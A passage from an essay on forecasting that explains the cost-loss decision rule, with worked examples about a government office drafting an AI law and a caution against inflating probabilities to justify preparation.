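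In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) tested Bayesian networks on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. He scored them by how reliably they ranked events that happened above events that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best network scored 0.94. A simpler method scored 0.985. It averaged the forecasts, gave more weight to accurate and active forecasters, and then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. A complicated model can therefore do worse than a good average. The study doesn't test the trigger calculation, though, because Martin's networks used facts about the forecasts, such as their distance from the crowd's, and did not include trigger events.

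### Separating the probability from the decision

People sometimes want a higher forecast because they want governments to prepare. They don't need one, because preparing for an unlikely event can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. The cost-loss rule, which is common in weather forecasting, compares the cost of preparing, *C*, with the loss that preparation would prevent if the event happened, *L*. Preparing is worthwhile on average if

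*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a government office can draft an AI law for $200,000. If Congress acts without a good draft, it will pass a worse law that costs the country an extra $20 million. The draft is then worth its cost if the chance that Congress acts is above 1%. At a 3% chance, the draft saves $600,000 on average, three times its cost. But if Congress would use the draft only one time in five, the average saving falls to $120,000 and the threshold rises to 5%, so the office shouldn't write it.

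Now suppose the office had inflated its forecast from 3% to 15% to win support for the draft. Another office sees the 15% and considers spending $2 million to hire inspectors early. Hiring early would also save $20 million if Congress acted. At 15%, it appears to gain $1 million on average, but at the original 3% it loses $1.4 million. The 3% forecast would have justified the draft but not the early hiring.

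The rule can also account for Taleb's objection that probabilities leave out how bad an event could be. Someone who fears an extreme outcome should raise *L*, which lowers the threshold, and leave *p* unchanged. If *L* is very uncertain, the office can calculate the threshold for several values of *L* and see whether the decision changes.

It may be better to wait for the trigger before spending much. In the invented case with a 5.2% yearly chance of action, if preparation costs $1 million and would save $20 million if action occurs, preparing now gains only $40,000 on average. Waiting for a trigger means paying the $1 million in only 30% of years and gains $600,000 on average, but it also means being unprepared in the unlikely event of action without a trigger.

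Waiting for the trigger works only if there is time to finish afterward. An office that needed four months to write a draft would have been too late for the PATRIOT Act, which became law less than two months after the September 11 attacks.
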